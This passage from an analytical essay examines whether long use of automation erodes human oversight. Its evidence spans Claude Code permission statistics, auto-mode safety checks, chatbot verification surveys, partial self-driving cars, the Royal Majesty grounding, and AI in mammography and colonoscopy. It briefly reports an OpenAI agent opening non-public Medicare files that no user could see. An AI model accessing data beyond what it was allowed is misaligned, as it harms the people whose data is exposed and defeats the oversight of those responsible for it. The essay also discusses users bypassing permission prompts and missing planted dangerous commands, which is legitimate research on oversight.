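The matter will be hard to settle from future records because the default has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on most of its subscription plans in "auto mode", in which a program checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A new user can now give up manual approval without deciding to. Even before the change, automatic approval was common well beyond the most experienced users. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command, and a quarter of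 interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

The people with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product while others dropped out. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so these people may have been unusual from the start.

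Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first session. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the other 80 do, then 20 of the remaining 50 users approve everything automatically. The share has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the real increase comes from people leaving.

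Anthropic notes in a footnote that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The records show that people interrupt more often on complex tasks. But in Anthropic's data on companies that build their own agents with Claude, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. People seem to be less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably more likely, though approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

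Even a clear rise or fall in interventions is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. Anthropic presents rising interruptions among customers as a sign of active supervision, and falling interventions among staff as a sign that the agent needs less supervision. Both interpretations could be true, but then the number of interventions alone doesn't measure how good the supervision is.

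We can't tell whether experienced users catch a larger share of errors without knowing how many errors users missed. Suppose new users face 10 errors in 100 turns and catch 4, while experienced users, who take on harder tasks, face 20 and catch 7. The experienced users interrupt more often but catch a smaller share of the errors, 35% compared with 40%. Anthropic's study recorded the number of interruptions but not the number of errors.

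Other evidence from Anthropic gives some reason for concern about missed errors. In its experiment on step-by-step approval, paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through. Anthropic also had a model examine real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

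The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often serious harm occurs in general. People also chose which mode to use, and those who chose to approve each action may have been doing riskier work. The analysis doesn't separate new users from experienced ones. It does show that manual approval fails to stop some serious errors in real use, as it did in a test.

### Knowledge of the task

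What a person knows about the work may matter more than how long they have used the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

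The most relevant results concern sessions with problems, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user.

| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, with firm evidence such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group (software or other). Differences in task choice therefore explain less of the gap than they might in the simpler comparison of new and experienced users. Most of the improvement in partial success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so people may need only a working knowledge of a subject to correct an agent that has gone wrong.

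This fits Bainbridge's argument that people supervise a machine better if they understand the job it has taken over. The accountant knows what the month-end totals should look like, so she can tell the agent that its script has counted an invoice twice. Her advantage comes from knowing the subject, not from closeness to the AI, and she could have it on her first day with the agent.

These ratings are partly circular, like those of chatbot users. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session in which the user's corrections worked would make the user look more expert and the session more successful. Success was also judged partly by whether users told the agent that it had done what they wanted, so people who communicate more may appear to succeed more often.

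The results suggest that knowledge of the task helps people recover from errors they already know about, such as those revealed by a failed test. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps people discover other errors, because a session with an undetected error might not count as troubled. This could happen if the accountant's script ran smoothly but applied last year's tax rate.

### Misjudging how much time an AI saves

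People who know their work well can still misjudge whether AI helps them. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

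The developers were present for all of the work, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can't tell from that time alone whether she would have needed one and a half hours or three without it. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment who gave every problem to the AI lacked the same kind of comparison.

The trial concerns judgements of speed, so it doesn't show that developers miss errors in AI-written code. The developers in it also had long experience with their own projects, which isn't the same as long experience with AI tools. But even after using AI, they were wrong about whether it had helped, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much time they save.

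The slowdown may no longer apply. METR's later follow-up, with newer tools, pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because some developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. People's performance without a tool becomes harder to measure as they come to depend on it, and if they hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, the remaining tasks will understate its benefit.

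### Trust and everyday checking

Most chatbot users have no test suite, so noticing an error depends on checking the answer. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, two-thirds of them daily users, and found no detectable relationship between trusting a chatbot's answers and checking them (correlation 0.01, margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17). About 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trusted the answers.

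Pyae suggests that checking is a routine, like proofreading, which people keep up whether or not they distrust the chatbot. If so, close users could come to trust a chatbot more without checking it less. Pyae's suggestion also fits the fixed checking habits in Yazan and colleagues' experiment on warm chatbots.

The evidence for this reading is weak. Trust and checking were each measured with a single statement, which makes real relationships harder to detect. The correlation between them is also less stable than the paper suggests. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rated questions, the correlation changed from 0.01 to −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. That range is compatible with either no relationship or a modest tendency for people with more trust to check less.

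A correlation near zero could also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. Trust may lead some people to check less, while others trust a chatbot because they have checked it often and found it reliable. And a comparison between people can't show how one person's checking changes over time. A careful student might always check more than her less careful friend, and still check less in June than she did in January.

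The survey's most important limitation is that people described their own habits. It is easy to claim to double-check, and the survey didn't record whether anyone did or whether they found any errors. Respondents were mostly young, mostly students and mostly from technical fields. Because so many were frequent users, the survey can't show whether long use changes how people check.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times in about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of respondents in the first survey to 96% in the third. Each time, respondents also received four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints, and could use ChatGPT to solve them.

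Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The share who thought they could prove their solution correct was about 14 points lower than the share who believed it was. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that AI has moved the difficulty from finding a solution to verifying one.

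The idea is reasonable, but the study can't establish it because it had no group without AI. People might have been just as overconfident about the optimisation problem on their own. The questions about belief and proof were only for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures may include people who hadn't. The groups were also very small. The 48% matches 11 correct answers out of 23 and the 95% matches 20 out of 21, so the two figures may not describe the same group.

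The study's respondents changed between surveys, as some people left and others joined. There were 21 in the first, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, so the rise in daily use could partly reflect who answered. The fall in accuracy is between easy problems and hard ones, so it doesn't show that people became worse at judging AI as they used it more. The researchers call the work a pilot study and ran no statistical tests on the changes.

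A stronger study would give the same people new problems every month, plant a known number of errors in the AI's answers and record which answers they checked. This would distinguish people who check less because they have learned where the AI is reliable from those who have simply stopped checking.

### A failure no user could see

Even careful users can only check what they can see. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August. No user could have noticed, so having more experience with the agent or checking its answers more carefully would not have helped. A study that counts complaints and interruptions would have missed the failure.

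## Long-term use of automation in cars, ships and hospitals

In cars, ships and hospitals, some of a machine's errors come to light even if the user never notices them, because the ship runs aground or the patient turns out to have cancer. Researchers have also studied people in these settings for longer than most laboratory experiments last. Drivers paid less attention to the road as they got used to cars that steer themselves. In one study, doctors detected fewer growths without AI after working with it for a few months, though a later study found no lasting decline. Knowledge of the task seems to protect people from a machine's errors more than familiarity with the machine.

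### A month with a car that steers itself

A car with partial automation keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers change as they get used to such cars. They lent volunteers a car for four weeks and filmed them driving it.

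In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten people drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system while researchers recorded how often they handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. They may still have held the wheel most of the time, because a 17-fold increase can start from a very low rate.

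The same Volvos had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver. People using it were no more disengaged than when they drove manually. This fits the idea that being involved in each step keeps people attentive, but only four of the ten drivers still used cruise control on its own once they knew both systems.

A larger study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), covered 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was highly distracted throughout, for more than 30% of the time according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The researchers had recruited this group from people who drove a lot on highways, where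 the system works best, so these drivers may have grown comfortable with it within days. They also had newer software, and the study can't separate its effect from that of their highway driving.

All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. But drivers chose when to switch it on, and they may have chosen quiet stretches of road where they would have been more tempted to pick up a phone anyway.

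### Learning when the car will complain

Tesla's Autopilot has a safeguard against inattention, and drivers learned how it worked. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

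| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Hands already on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Escalated warnings fell, which Mueller and colleagues treat as evidence that safeguards can shape behaviour. But the first and last rows imply that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. Around the time of a reminder, drivers in week 4 also looked away from the road more and spent more time on things other than driving. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated.

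Drivers learned from experience when Autopilot sounds an alarm, but this doesn't help them predict when it will steer badly. The researchers didn't record how many steering errors drivers missed. They analysed only the seconds around each reminder, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Paying less attention could be reasonable if the car were reliable enough, as Moray and Inagaki argue about automation in general. A month is too short for a driver to learn whether it is. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, or about 870 each. If Autopilot made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, a driver would have a 92% chance of seeing none in that distance.

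Owners' opinions of partial automation offer little reassurance, because they reflect how safe people feel, not whether they know where the system fails. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users thought it safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving manually. Many also misunderstood what a lockout is for, including people whose own cars had one. In Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving*, most owners who had received attention reminders called them helpful and said they felt safer with them.

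One IIHS test provides evidence to the contrary. Researchers used a large pink teddy bear in a bright yellow jacket to test how attentive drivers were in a Mercedes with partial automation, and InsideEVs reports that such systems may make drivers more aware of their surroundings. Drivers who no longer have to steer can pay more attention to the road, but the month-long studies suggest that many use their phones instead.

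### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the causes in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, and in a series of letters.

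The NTSB found that the ship's GPS antenna cable separated about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind, current and waves. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it treated the estimate as a GPS position and stopped correcting for the wind and sea.

The ship had left at noon, according to the book chapter *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, and Marine Link reports that it ran aground at 22:25 the next day. The failure therefore went unnoticed for about 34 hours. The 17-mile error grew by an average of half a mile an hour, too slowly to look wrong at any single moment.

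The GPS receiver showed a warning, but Marine Link reports that the receiver was in the chart room, which officers seldom visited at sea. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which works out a position without GPS, using radio signals sent from land. The NTSB expected Loran-C to be reasonably accurate in that area, so comparing the two positions would have exposed the error.

The ship also had an alarm for shallow water. The crew should have set it to sound at three metres below the keel but left it at zero, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. Set at three metres, it would have sounded as the ship passed over two other shoals before the grounding.

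Having several instruments helps only if they can fail independently. The NTSB says the autopilot's off-track alarm compared positions and was set to a limit of 200 metres. The ship went 17 miles off course without this alarm alerting the crew, probably because both positions were calculated from the ship's speed and heading, so they could agree even when both were wrong.

The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as the probable cause. It also blamed inadequate international standards for training and for the design of automated systems, and an inefficient layout of the bridge displays. The accident shows that people can supervise a machine for more than a day, with the means to check it on board, and still miss a large error. A single accident can't show that experience with automation makes officers careless.

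### Wrong advice about mammograms

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
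|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Their greater knowledge of mammograms probably explains the difference. Familiarity with the system can't, because it was new to all of them. Still, even the very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

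The inexperienced radiologists also had little confidence in themselves. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. Someone with so little confidence in her own judgement has no reason to prefer it when the AI disagrees.

The radiologists had a suggestion for every reading, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong ratings they would have made without one. The sequence of suggestions was also unusually misleading, with the first ten all correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

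AI has done much better in actual screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and did 44% fewer readings. MASAI didn't test whether radiologists noticed the AI's errors. Radiologists can accept many of the AI's mistakes and still find more cancers overall, as long as those mistakes are rare.

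Training in how AI works may not be enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Sánchez describes another trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had received AI literacy training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists were asked why they changed their ratings or their confidence after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. In those cases, agreement with the AI may have reassured them without making them look at the image again.

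### Detection after the AI is switched off

A doctor who works with AI for a long time might also lose some of her own skill. During a colonoscopy, she moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

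Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to an interview with the researchers in The Hospitalist. The researchers had expected experience to protect doctors from such a decline. It appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes it less likely that one unusual person or hospital caused it.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker, another AI researcher, notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes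 in the middle of the study.

Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor who is used to the AI marking growths may search the screen less actively, even when the AI is off. This habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but until it was reversed, it would harm patients in the same way. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who hand part of a task to AI turn their attention to other parts of it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

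A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
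|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors found polyps less often after the AI was removed, five found them more often, and two stayed about the same.

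The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep using AI, because its doctors would remain in the same position as the Polish doctors.

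The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points, close to the six-point drop in Poland. The trial counted larger polyps of any kind instead of adenomas, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

If doctors do lose skill, they also become worse at noticing the AI's errors. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 growths, and a doctor's own search finds five of those. If her detection falls by a fifth, about the size of the Polish decline, she finds four. One more patient goes home with an undetected growth, and the AI seems more reliable to her because she knows of four misses instead of five.

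### Expertise and familiarity

Long experience can mean *expertise*, which is knowledge of the task (such as what a healthy bowel looks like), or *familiarity*, which is knowledge of the machine (such as when it tends to sound an alarm). The two usually grow together, since a radiologist who has used an AI for five years has also spent those years reading mammograms, but they can have opposite effects.

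In the mammography experiment, participants differed in expertise but were all new to the machine, and the experts were better at resisting wrong advice. The Tesla study comes closer to isolating familiarity with the machine. Its participants had all been driving before the study, so a month probably changed their familiarity with Autopilot much more than their driving skill, and their attention declined. Mueller and colleagues point out that the drivers were also getting used to a new car, which could explain part of the change.

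Familiarity with AI may also erode doctors' expertise, but the evidence is one observational study of colonoscopy that a later trial didn't confirm. Such a loss would fit Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer practise. If it does occur, even doctors with decades of experience could catch fewer of the AI's errors each year.

Familiarity with a machine seems to help when it includes the machine's failures. The taxi driver who knows which bridge his app gets wrong has learned something useful about it, and trainees who had seen an alarm fail were less complacent about it afterwards. The Tesla drivers got hundreds of reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, but may have seen the car make few serious mistakes.

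Studies that measure only years of experience mix the two effects. A researcher could separate them by comparing experts and novices who are both new to an AI, then following both groups as they use it. Pedersen and colleagues came close to this design but measured how many polyps the doctors found, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

### Making failures visible

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers needed a source of information independent of the faulty one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor's own search can be such a source, but only if she searches before looking at the AI's marks. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. A hospital that measures only the combined result can miss a decline in its doctors' own performance if the AI is good enough to compensate.

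Some failures show up only across many cases. Sánchez cites a widely used type of hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested one such model already in use. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher risk score only 63% of the time, when chance would be 50%. A nurse can see that one prediction was wrong, but she would need records of many patients to find out that the model is only slightly better than chance.

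Incident reports cover many users, but they mostly record failures that cause harm. If the *Royal Majesty* had drifted 17 miles in open water and someone had then repaired the cable, there might have been no investigation. IIHS researcher Ian Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash he knew of that involved partial automation. This doesn't show how often drivers disengage without crashing, or how often attentive drivers prevent a crash, because neither usually leads to an investigation.

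Hospitals can also follow patients to see what the readers missed. MASAI counted *interval cancers*, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the higher detection rate with AI was not followed by more cancers appearing later. These figures describe a whole screening programme, and an individual radiologist learns from them only if someone tells her which of her own patients were later diagnosed with cancer and shows her the earlier mammograms again.
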